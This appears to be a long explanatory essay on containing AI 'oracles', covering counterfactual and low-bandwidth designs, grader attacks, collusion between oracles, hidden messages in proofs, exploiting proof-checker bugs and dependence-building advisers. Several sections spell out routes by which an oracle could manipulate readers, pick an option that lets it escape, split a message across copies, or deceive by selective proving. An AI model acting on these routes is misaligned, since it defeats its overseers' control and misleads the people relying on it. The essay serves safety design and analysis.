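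Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the startup's chance of success if the oracle announces the set *C*. Requiring only that *f*(*C*) lies in *C* would still leave the oracle a choice, because the set containing only 10 percent and the set containing only 90 percent both meet this condition. The range from 0 to 100 percent also meets it but gives the founder no information.

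He therefore requires that

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

Here *C*′ is any subset of the announced set, including the empty set, that readers might adopt and act on. The equation requires the announced set to contain exactly the results that this could produce. The value *f*(∅) is the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. Several sets may satisfy the equation, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle must announce that one.

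The calculation is simple if the oracle may announce only intervals and three conditions hold. A higher forecast must never lower the outcome, the reaction must change without jumps as the forecast changes, and the reaction to an interval must lie within the range of reactions to the single values in it. One end of the interval is then the outcome that would occur without any forecast. The other end is the value eventually reached by announcing that outcome, then announcing the outcome that results, and so on.

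Heitzig's rule also works for quantities other than probabilities, such as the profit of the company, which would be 6 if nobody read the prediction. If the reaction to ranges meets the conditions, the sequence is 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, and the oracle announces the interval from 6 to 10.5. A counterfactual oracle would give the lower end as its answer, and a predictor scored after publication would settle on the upper end.

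For the startup, Heitzig assumes a 40 percent chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. The sequence goes 40, 31, 27 and so on down to 10 percent, so under the same conditions the interval is 10 to 40 percent. It leaves out 90 percent, even though that prediction would come true if announced. An alternative rule includes every self-fulfilling value and gives a range of 10 to 90 percent. In a numerical example where ambiguity pulls the outcome towards 40 percent, the startup's chance of success is about 41 percent if the oracle announces this wider range.

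The designer's choice of rule could therefore matter a lot to the founder. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, but either one takes the decision away from the oracle, and people can inspect the rule in advance. A wide range may also be of little use to someone deciding whether to invest.

It is also hard to estimate how people would react to announcements that the oracle never makes, because outcomes can be observed only for the announcements it does make. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Random erasures could supply part of the missing evidence, since they show what happens when people receive no answer.

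### When people consult other oracles

Suppose an erasure hides the forecast for the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, and the investor asks another oracle the same question. Investors read the second oracle's forecast and influence the profit, which the grader then uses to score the hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this can nullify the design. People want to know the expected profit if both oracles' answers stay hidden, E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), but the first oracle predicts E(*F* | *E*₁), which allows for people reading the other oracle's answer.

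If the investor keeps asking copies of the same oracle until one of the answers isn't erased, the design has no benefit in this example. Training on the hidden answers teaches every copy to predict the profit that follows a published forecast, so the forecasts rise to 10.5, as they would without erasures.

A rule against asking again solves this for one owner but not for several. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that different groups might build their own oracles to predict the stock market. If each group makes its own random draw, one group's answer will usually be public while another's is hidden, so the oracles will learn from the effects of each other's forecasts. Those forecasts can then become self-fulfilling even if no oracle intends it.

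If two owners each independently hide 1 percent of their oracle's answers, both answers are hidden only once in 10,000 questions. Training only on those cases would leave about 100 usable cases out of a million questions. If both owners used the same random draw, the number would return to 10,000. Competing banks would then have to give up their forecasts at the same time, which is when a bank would gain the most from secretly keeping its own.

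### Attacks on the grader

Wei Dai first wrote that tampering with the reward "can't happen" if a secure automatic system only measures the distance between the answer and the label. Dai changed his mind after Turner's objection about the physical grader. He still asked whether the risk would be much smaller than in ordinary training if the answer sat in a memory buffer, with almost no processing, until a simple formula compared it with an independently produced label.

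It probably would be, because the answer would have few opportunities to affect the machine. But simple software can have unexpected faults. In their paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. Such an attack is harder to detect here because people have promised not to read the answers that the grader receives.

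Rare erasures make the design more sensitive to any remaining fault. Suppose erasures occur 1 percent of the time and a perfect forecast earns a reward of 1 when they do, so its expected reward is 0.01. Suppose also that a manipulative answer, when read, has a probability *q* of persuading a reader to reopen the episode and give the oracle a reward of 1. People read the answer 99 percent of the time, so manipulation has an expected reward of 0.99*q*, which is higher than 0.01 if *q* is above about 1 percent. If erasures occur 10 percent of the time, *q* must be above about 11 percent for manipulation to earn more than a perfect forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the shutdown makes *q* zero.

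An attacker could also be someone other than the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke described their designs as "both safe and useful". Wei Dai considered this wrong or misleading, and listed several problems that affect counterfactual oracles and other predictors. In one, the oracle predicts that a hostile government or AI will control its reward by the time the outcome is known, so it gives answers that this controller would reward. Because the oracle doesn't know whether an erasure will occur, it gives the same answers when people read them, and those readers may act on advice that serves the controller.

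In a stranger version, the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will one day alter its training signal, so it chooses answers to suit them. An oracle on the real Earth that reasons the same way would give the same answers, with real consequences.

Both problems are smaller for short-term questions with numerical answers. Suppose the oracle's honest forecast is 30 percent, and it sees a 1 percent chance that a hostile controller will record the outcome as "yes" whatever happens. If it is scored by squared error, it reports 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307, which is only 0.7 percentage points too high. A takeover is also less likely to happen before the question is settled if that takes a week rather than thirty years. A long written answer gives the controller more to reward, since it can contain a message without being less accurate.

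### Harmful answers that nobody sought

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but its answers can still harm them. Suppose it estimates that a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing this honest forecast may start a run that destroys the bank. The oracle gets no reward for the collapse, but training won't discourage such forecasts either, because it scores only the ones that nobody read.

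The oracle might also produce a manipulative message by accident, particularly early in training, when its answers are poor. This is extremely unlikely if the answers are random strings. With 27 possible characters, the chance of producing any particular 100-character message is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. An accident is more likely if the oracle has learned from human writing, because it then produces fluent text, and human writing contains many threats, pleas and persuasive falsehoods.

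Such accidents are more likely if the oracle cannot predict people exactly and has to approximate them, which is another item on Wei Dai's list. If someone asks what a panel of experts would recommend after a year of study, the oracle might in effect predict a panel that reasons like people but has different values. It could then persuasively recommend something the real experts would reject. An erasure would reveal the error only if the real panel did the year of study and the grader could compare its recommendation with the oracle's.

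None of these harms requires the oracle to want anything, so changing its reward cannot fully prevent them. The bank's owners would have to control who sees the forecast. A designer can prevent the accidental message and the misleading recommendation by restricting the form of the answer, for example to a single number, which cannot contain either.

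## Limiting how much the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list, *L*. People fix the list in advance and leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. Once the oracle has chosen, people read the answer and act on it, and the grader sets the reward before the episode ends.

In the release model, this oracle would still prefer *e*, but *e* is not on the list. The remedy therefore works without changing that preference, as long as people have judged the list correctly.

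### Counting options in bits

Engineers measure the size of a choice in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so choosing from a list of 32 answers conveys 5 bits (2⁵ = 32). Picking one letter of the alphabet takes about 5 bits, while a 100-character message using 27 possible characters carries about 475. With 5 bits, an oracle can select among outcomes that people have already considered, but it cannot compose a threat or a blueprint.

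A short list also limits how much riskier the oracle's choice can be than a random one. Suppose each of 32 options independently has a 1 percent chance of hidden consequences that favour the oracle. A random choice has a 1 percent chance of being one of these. An oracle that recognizes them can pick one whenever the list contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5 percent. In general, choosing among *n* options can multiply the average risk by at most *n*. A list of 1,024 options would almost certainly contain at least one that favours the oracle.

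The number of bits in an oracle's answer does not measure how much harm each possible answer can do. An oracle needs only one bit to tell a general whether to launch a missile.

A designer who wants more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter. Safety would then depend on the estimate, because nobody could inspect all the permitted answers. Even 10 characters allow about 200 trillion messages. One entrant in Armstrong's *Contest* suggested asking the oracle how many bits it would need to do serious harm. An oracle that intended harm could exaggerate the number, and no grader could safely check it.

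The list of possible answers can also grow quickly. Another entry would use the oracle to find the most serious bug in a program, with each answer giving a line and a type of bug. For a program with 10,000 lines and 16 types of bug, there are 160,000 possible answers, or about 17 bits. The entrant suggests using existing fault-finding software to reduce the number. A third entry would use the oracle to choose which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster, in any combination. For a city with 100 neighbourhoods, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, or 100 bits. If the oracle could name only one neighbourhood or none, there would be 101, or less than 7 bits.

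### Setting the reward

The list defines only part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies and the question of which one's stock will do best over the next week. If the chosen stock finishes in place *r*, the reward is

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list. With 32 stocks, first place earns 1, last place earns 0, and fifth place earns (32 − 5)/(32 − 1) = 27/31, or about 0.87.

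This reward favours steady stocks over likely winners. Suppose one stock is certain to finish fifth and another is equally likely to finish first or last. The steady stock has an expected reward of 0.87 and the other has 0.5, so the oracle names a stock that has no chance of finishing first. A questioner who wants the likeliest winner should instead give a reward of 1 for first place and 0 for any other place.

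The grader can also be a person who judges the result after acting on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what people want without an explicit definition. In *Contest*, Armstrong gives the example of asking which of his friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks, partly to learn what he means by "surprise". He accepts that this lets the AI influence his idea of the word, but the AI can only name one of a few friends, so it has only about three bits of influence.

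### When the answer changes the outcome

People read the answers for which a low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded, so the oracle can gain by making self-fulfilling predictions. The questioner therefore has to choose questions for which such predictions do little harm.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Let the list include a blank answer, ∅, and let *o* be the oracle's output. The condition is

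arg max E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(*R*(*o*′)),

where "arg max" means the answer *o*′ on the list with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer if the oracle says nothing, and the right side is the best answer if people read what it says. When the two match, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

"Which of these 32 towns will get the most rain next week?" passes the test, because the answer doesn't affect the rain.

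The question about stocks can fail this test. Suppose that without an answer, a large company's shares would rise 8 percent, a small company's 5 percent, and all the others less. If the oracle names the large company, investors buy its shares and raise its gain by 1 percentage point. If it names the small company, they raise its gain by 10 points, because so few of its shares are for sale. The large company would win by 9 − 5 = 4 points if named, and the small one by 15 − 8 = 7. Chance movements in the market are less likely to overturn the wider margin, so the oracle names the small company, which would not have won without the announcement.

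If investors added only 2 points to the small company, it would finish behind the large one at 7 percent, and the question would pass. In Armstrong's version, the programmer invests discreetly, which helps keep this effect small.

### Options that only look safe

People can also put a dangerous option on the list without realizing it. In a *Contest* entry called "Consequentialist", people list actions, carry out the one the oracle picks, and later reward the oracle according to how good the consequences were. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to appear and one of the actions would stop it, the oracle could recommend a different action that lets the hostile AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward.

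Short episodes reduce this risk, as they do for a counterfactual oracle. But people could still miss the danger, because the wording of the chosen action would not reveal it.

A single choice between acceptable options can be enough for an oracle to escape. In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post about getting useful answers from an untrustworthy oracle, Gwern describes a plan to cure cancer that needs a database. Two reputable products would work, but people are more likely to leave the default password unchanged on one of them. An oracle that is trying to escape chooses that one, and outsiders copy the oracle from the exposed database.

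Another commenter objected that Gwern had let the oracle decide a particularly important detail. Choosing between two finished plans gives the oracle less influence than choosing which detail of a plan to alter. This is a good reason for people to write the options themselves. If the oracle helps write a plan, it makes many choices that aren't counted in the bits of its final answer.

### Two oracles and one long answer

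Suppose people trust only answers of 5 bits or fewer, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe answers, but together they could produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, including some that nobody has checked. If one combination is a message that leads to an oracle's release, each oracle can send half of it.

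The oracles can do this even if each is myopic. If the grader needs both halves to judge either one, the first oracle's episode is still open when people read the complete message, so it can still gain from being released. As with a single oracle, attempting release is worth the risk if the reward is large enough given the chance of success. That chance depends on the other oracle sending its half, and identical copies might be fairly confident of this because they reason in the same way.

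Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half, shutting that oracle down, and only then asking for the second. This works if the first half can be checked alone. For a program with 32 files of 32 functions each, people could ask which file contains the worst bug, have experts search that file, and then ask which function contains the bug. But the experts may already have found the bug during their search, in which case the second answer would add little.

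### Can a yes-or-no oracle steer events?

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different transcripts. If the oracle may also answer "undetermined", the number rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The number grows further if the oracle can choose when to reply, so operators should deliver every answer after the same delay.

According to an argument made on AI safety forums, even a yes-or-no oracle is dangerous. In this scenario, the oracle answers correctly until people trust it. It works out a procedure for achieving its own goal, which can be written as a string of zeros and ones. Over many questions, it then gives the answers that lead people to carry out the procedure, returning to correct answers whenever they become suspicious.

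Counting all possible transcripts overstates the oracle's freedom. If every question has one correct answer and the oracle always gives it, only one transcript is possible. If it must get at least 18 of the 20 right to keep people's trust, it can choose among 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 transcripts, and its choice conveys less than 8 bits. It has more freedom on questions whose answers nobody can check or where the evidence is evenly balanced, because neither answer would look like a mistake.

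The argument also assumes that the oracle has a goal that extends beyond the current episode. A wrong answer to the seventh question loses reward immediately and may help the oracle only after the twentieth. If the grader gives each answer its final score before the next question, a myopic oracle has no reason to give that wrong answer. An oracle whose goal spans many episodes might still give it. If the operators erase its memory between questions, that oracle must also work out what its earlier runs did and what its later runs will do.

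Commenters on *How to safely use an optimizer* discussed whether oracles could cooperate in this way even after people scrapped some of them and trained replacements. The author replied that this would require a kind of perfect coordination, because each oracle would have to predict how much people had already learned about all kinds of questions.

Designers still can't be sure that training will produce a myopic oracle. A commenter on *Contest* considered subtracting the losses on other questions from the loss on the current one, so that the oracle would gain nothing by helping its other runs. But gradient descent treats the subtracted losses as unaffected by the current answer, so training proceeds exactly as before. The forum argument is a good reason not to rely on the one-bit limit alone, but it does not show that a myopic yes-or-no oracle would steer anyone.

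A questioner could also deliberately extract a long message by asking for a program and then asking whether its first bit is 1, whether its second bit is 1, and so on. A 1,000-byte program would take 8,000 questions. This works even if the oracle has no hidden goal, but it usually breaks the rule about settling each answer first, because nobody can test the program until all the bits have arrived.

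### Repairs and what they cost

Settling each answer before asking the next question can take a long time. In one *Contest* entry, the oracle predicts which of several private prison companies will best prevent its prisoners from reoffending, and the result is measured after eight years. Under this rule, the oracle could answer one such question every eight years.

Resetting the oracle regularly can remove its incentive to build trust for later use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can give either the most helpful answer or one that makes the user more dependent on it. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises as the user becomes more dependent.

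In Oberman's numerical example, the first dependence-building answer costs 0.1 in approval and then adds 0.01 in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95 percent of the one before. Over a session of *n* rounds, the later gains are worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

This is about 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16, so the adviser never builds dependence if the operators reset the relationship every 15 rounds, but it does if they reset it every 16. These numbers depend on the values chosen for the example, so they do not give a safe session length for a real system.

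In the model, the same answer has more effect when people follow it more often, so checking the list once may not be enough. A mayor may at first treat a "yes" to an evacuation as one opinion among several, but order the evacuation automatically after a year of good advice. Oberman proves that a check made only at deployment can't guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss of control. Limiting how often people follow the advice would help, as would frequent resets, but both lose some of the benefit of good advice, and neither reverses harm already done.

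Showing the oracle only a random sample of the options reduces the chance that it can choose a dangerous one. Suppose people have written 1,024 acceptable plans, one of which has a hidden flaw. If they show the oracle only 32 of these, drawn at random, there is a 32/1,024 chance, or about 3 percent, that the flawed plan is among them. However, the best plan will probably be missing too. On average, the best of the 32 ranks about 31st among the 1,024.

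*How to safely use an optimizer* extends this to answers that people can't list in advance. It uses a hash function, which assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1. People choose the function at random and accept an answer only if its number is 0 and a program confirms that it does the job. Let *S* be the number of answers that do the job and *D* the number of those that are dangerous. Then

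chance that any dangerous answer remains ≤ *D*/*m*;

chance that no working answer remains < *m*/*S*.

If a trillion answers work, a thousand of them are dangerous, and *m* is 100 million, then the first chance is at most 1 in 100,000 and the second is below 1 in 10,000. The accepted answer can be long, so this method drops the short list but still aims to limit the oracle's choice.

It works only if dangerous answers are rare among those that satisfy the request. One commenter doubted this for very ambitious requests, because most solutions might involve technology powerful enough to take over the world. People also don't know *S* or *D*, so they have to guess *m*. If the oracle returns nothing, they may be tempted to lower *m* and try again. A deceptive oracle could withhold safe answers until *m* was low enough to let a dangerous one through.

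### Evidence about narrow channels

Researchers do not appear to have measured how much an AI can influence people through a short list of answers. Oberman's work is a mathematical model, and it assumes that the adviser can recommend any action the user could take, which a 5-bit oracle cannot do.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analyses 11,273 conversations from a three-week experiment with 1,015 people to measure how often they relied on a chatbot for answers to subjective personal questions. They did so 4.4 percent of the time with a balanced chatbot, 5.4 percent with one that agreed with users and 5.5 percent with one that contradicted them. This is some evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can affect how much people rely on it, but these chatbots wrote freely, so the experiment doesn't show how a system limited to a few fixed answers could affect people.

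An experiment could test this by giving an adviser a secret goal and having it choose from a list of 2 answers, choose from a list of 32, or reply in free text. Comparing how often it achieved the goal in each case would show how much protection shorter lists provide.

### Choosing between the two designs

The low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles suit different questions.

| | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
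|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Any length, if an automatic grader can score it | One item from a short list |
| Protection against manipulation | Only answers that nobody reads earn a reward | The list leaves out manipulative messages |
| Answers available for training | Only those hidden by an erasure | All of them |
| Suitable question | What will a newspaper report next month? | Which of these 32 projects should we fund? |
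| Unsuitable question | How well will your advice work once we follow it? | What option have we failed to think of? |

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle asked it to report what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. One entry, for example, asks it to predict the best future posts on a research forum. A low-bandwidth oracle could not write such a post, but it could choose which of 32 existing drafts the researchers should develop.

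In another entry, three counterfactual oracles each draft an international treaty, and a low-bandwidth oracle picks the one most likely to achieve its aim. The entrant would reward the oracle that drafted the chosen treaty, which gives the drafters a reason to write whatever will persuade the low-bandwidth oracle. People also still have to read three long documents. It would be safer to reward each drafter only during an erasure, for predicting what human negotiators would have written, and to reward the low-bandwidth oracle for how well the chosen treaty works.

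## Requiring answers that can be checked

A questioner can accept a long answer from an untrusted oracle if a simple procedure can check it. Suppose someone asks whether 8051 is a prime number, and the oracle answers that it isn't, because 8051 = 83 × 97. Finding these factors by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The gap is far wider for large numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets today's computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

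The two factors are a certificate, which is extra material that comes with an answer and lets someone check it using a simple, trusted procedure. The person who multiplies the factors doesn't need to know how the oracle found them or what its goals are.

Some questions have a known short certificate for only one of the possible answers. If a delivery firm asks whether any route through its 50 stops is shorter than 400 kilometres, a route of 390 kilometres proves that the answer is yes. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works whenever the answer is no. Requiring a certificate protects the firm from a false yes, but an oracle could still find a route and withhold it, so the firm should treat the question as unanswered if it gets no certificate.

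### Formal proofs and a small checker

Mathematicians can get certificates for a much wider range of claims by writing proofs in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean is a widely used language of this kind. In *Lecture 14*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The software that helps people or AI systems construct a proof can be large and full of bugs, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users can also export a finished proof and check it on a separate machine.

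With a mathematical oracle, the operators would proceed as follows.

1. People write the question as a formal statement and list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a proof may use.
2. The oracle supplies an answer and a formal proof of it.
3. An isolated computer checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the statement people wrote, and that it uses only the permitted axioms.
4. If the proof passes, the operators release the answer. Otherwise they delete it and reset the oracle.

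Software for the third step already exists. An official Lean tool, Comparator, makes all three comparisons, and Lean's developers use it to check solutions that anyone can submit to a public leaderboard.

The grader can also reward a passing proof within the episode. It doesn't have to wait for an outcome that the answer might influence, and no human judge has to find the argument convincing.

### Computer algebra as a primitive oracle

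In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) looked for existing systems that safety researchers could study as simple oracles. They chose computer algebra systems, programs such as Mathematica and Maple that solve equations and calculate integrals. They rejected the general question-answering systems of the time because their designs varied too much to analyse rigorously.

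Computer algebra also turned out to be unreliable. These programs are large collections of separate algorithms, although they look like single systems with one consistent set of rules. In one of Sarma and Hay's examples, the program solves an equation like (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0 by simplifying the left side to *x* − 1, then reports the solution *x* = 1. At that value the original fraction is 0/0, which is undefined, so the equation has no solution. In another example, the program gives the integral of *x*ⁿ as *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1), which fails when *n* = −1, where the right answer is the logarithm of *x*.

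Such errors rarely trouble ordinary users, but they can spread through a long calculation. Sarma and Hay also worried that a more general AI could exploit these errors to give people wrong answers that are hard to detect.

Their remedy was to combine computer algebra with theorem provers, the family of programs that includes Lean. The safest version builds the algebra system inside the prover, which then proves that every simplification is correct. This would mean redoing work that they estimated at many hundreds of person-years. An easier version lets the two systems exchange results and marks each step that depends on unproven algebra, so that readers know which steps to doubt. They also called for proof checkers that could handle the combined systems.

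Sarma and Hay doubted that systems based on ordinary language would remain useful as components of advanced AI. Language models have since become the main source of new machine-written proofs, though nobody can analyse their inner workings rigorously. This lack of analysis matters less than they expected, because a proof checker can verify a proof without anyone analysing the system that wrote it.

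### Questioning a stronger prover

A certificate can also be a conversation. In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a powerful prover questions that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

Suppose an oracle claims that two railway maps are different, meaning that no renaming of the stations would turn one into the other. A checker can test this claim without searching through the possible renamings. It secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles the station names and asks the oracle which map it used. If the claim is true, the oracle can always tell. If the maps differ only in their station names, the shuffled map gives no clue, and the oracle is right only half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds with a false claim is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

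The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker can verify an answer by questioning the system that gave it, provided a computer could work out the answer with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if working it out would take an extremely long time. The question must still have a precise mathematical form.

Prover-verifier training applies a similar idea to answers in ordinary language. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. They then retrained the verifier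 on the new solutions and repeated the process. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as before the training.

Unlike a debate between two copies of an oracle, this method needs many problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong. It also offers much weaker protection than a formal proof, because a trained verifier recognizes errors like those it has seen, and people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on.

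### Whether the formal statement is the intended question

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that the statement is what they meant to ask. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this goes wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to say that there are no solutions in "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

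A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it impossible to prove, which would do little harm. Suppose engineers want proof that a bridge will carry every lorry weighing between 30 and 40 tonnes, but they swap the limits and ask about every lorry heavier than 40 tonnes and lighter than 30. No such lorry exists, so the statement is true of any bridge, and the oracle could prove it in one line and collect the full reward.

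Even an expert may have to read a lot of code to understand a formal statement. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom has announced a proof of another very large theorem, whose meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the crucial definitions.

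OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows that checking a proof doesn't always settle whether it answers the question. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community tested the proof with their own checkers and it passed. According to the same article, mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

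The method works best when the statement is short and uses only familiar definitions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines, but Lean's standard library already contains the definitions needed to state the hypothesis. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* reports that the Lean community found that the formal statement matched the usual one. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, the organizations behind Lean and its library said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

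An explanation that accompanies a valid proof can also mislead people. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an AI system a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the system corrected the factors without flagging the change and produced a valid proof. A reader told that Lean had accepted the translation might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

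The same paper found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in Lean needs five and so establishes less. Bastounis and his co-authors take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Because such mismatches can occur, operators who release an oracle's explanation along with a checked theorem should label the explanation as unchecked.

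### Faults in the checker

Programs that check proofs can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. An older version of Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

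A week earlier, Lean (2026) had repaired another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the Collatz fault, it did not affect proofs checked with Comparator.

Several checkers are still safer than one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. But this calculation assumes that faulty proofs arise by chance. An oracle could deliberately search for a proof that exploits both checkers at once, as the Collatz proof did.

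Checkers may also share faults if one copies another's design. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself, with the aim of proving that Lean's rules and parts of its kernel are correct. This work uncovered a kernel bug. In the Collatz case, however, Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it followed that part of the official code, according to the developers' account. Operators therefore need independently written checkers and need to keep each one up to date.

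### Messages in a proof

A proof that passes every check can still carry a message to its readers. With just one free yes-or-no choice per line, an oracle could encode about two megabytes of text or program code in a 17-million-line proof. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers prevents this, but allowing it to give a formal proof makes it possible again.

The operators can deal with it by showing the proof only to the checkers. People would then learn only that the theorem is true. This is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a design meets its specification, but a poor result for a mathematician who wants to understand why a theorem holds. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows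 a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

If people need to read the proof, a program can first put it in a standard form. The certificate for 8051 has only one possible form if the smaller factor must come first. Longer proofs leave the oracle more freedom. Ten independent steps can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, enough to encode about 22 bits, so the program would sort them by a fixed rule. It would also delete comments and replace the oracle's names for things with numbers. The oracle could still choose between different arguments for the same theorem. People could remove that choice only by demanding the first valid proof in some fixed ordering of all possible proofs, which would usually be impossible to find.

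The railway map test avoids this problem. Each question has only one passing reply, so an oracle that used its replies to send a message would fail.

### Choosing what to prove

An oracle that chooses which theorems to prove can mislead people without making any false claim. Suppose a bank is deciding between two encryption systems that both have a serious weakness. If the oracle proves the first system's weakness and doesn't mention the second's, the proof will pass any check, and the bank will probably adopt the second system without knowing about its weakness.

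People can reduce this influence by writing the statements themselves and publishing every question they put to the oracle, including those it failed to answer. Asking for a proof of the opposite statement would also help. If the oracle has been asked to prove the second system both secure and insecure, its silence about that system is more informative, although it could still withhold either proof.

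### Questions that have no proof

An oracle could not give a checkable proof for most answers about people and the future, such as a prediction that a company will sign a contract by Friday or that a pension reform will reduce poverty. It could prove that its forecast follows from a particular economic model, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the model.

Two proposals for using proofs to make AI safe depend on this step. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only on hardware that first checks a proof that the system meets human requirements. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aimed to have AI systems prove, using a mathematical model of their surroundings, that their actions would keep the risk of harm below a stated limit.

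Both proposals would require an oracle to provide a design or plan together with a proof that it satisfies a safety specification. This is reasonable for computer chips and software, because engineers can describe exactly how these are supposed to behave. Proving that a plan for containing an epidemic is safe would require a model of how millions of people respond to rules and rumours. If the model left out an important response, the plan could fail even though the proof was valid. The oracle could also exploit the omission, since it gets the same reward for a plan that is safe only in the model as for one that is safe in reality.

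### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which were much less thoroughly checked. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

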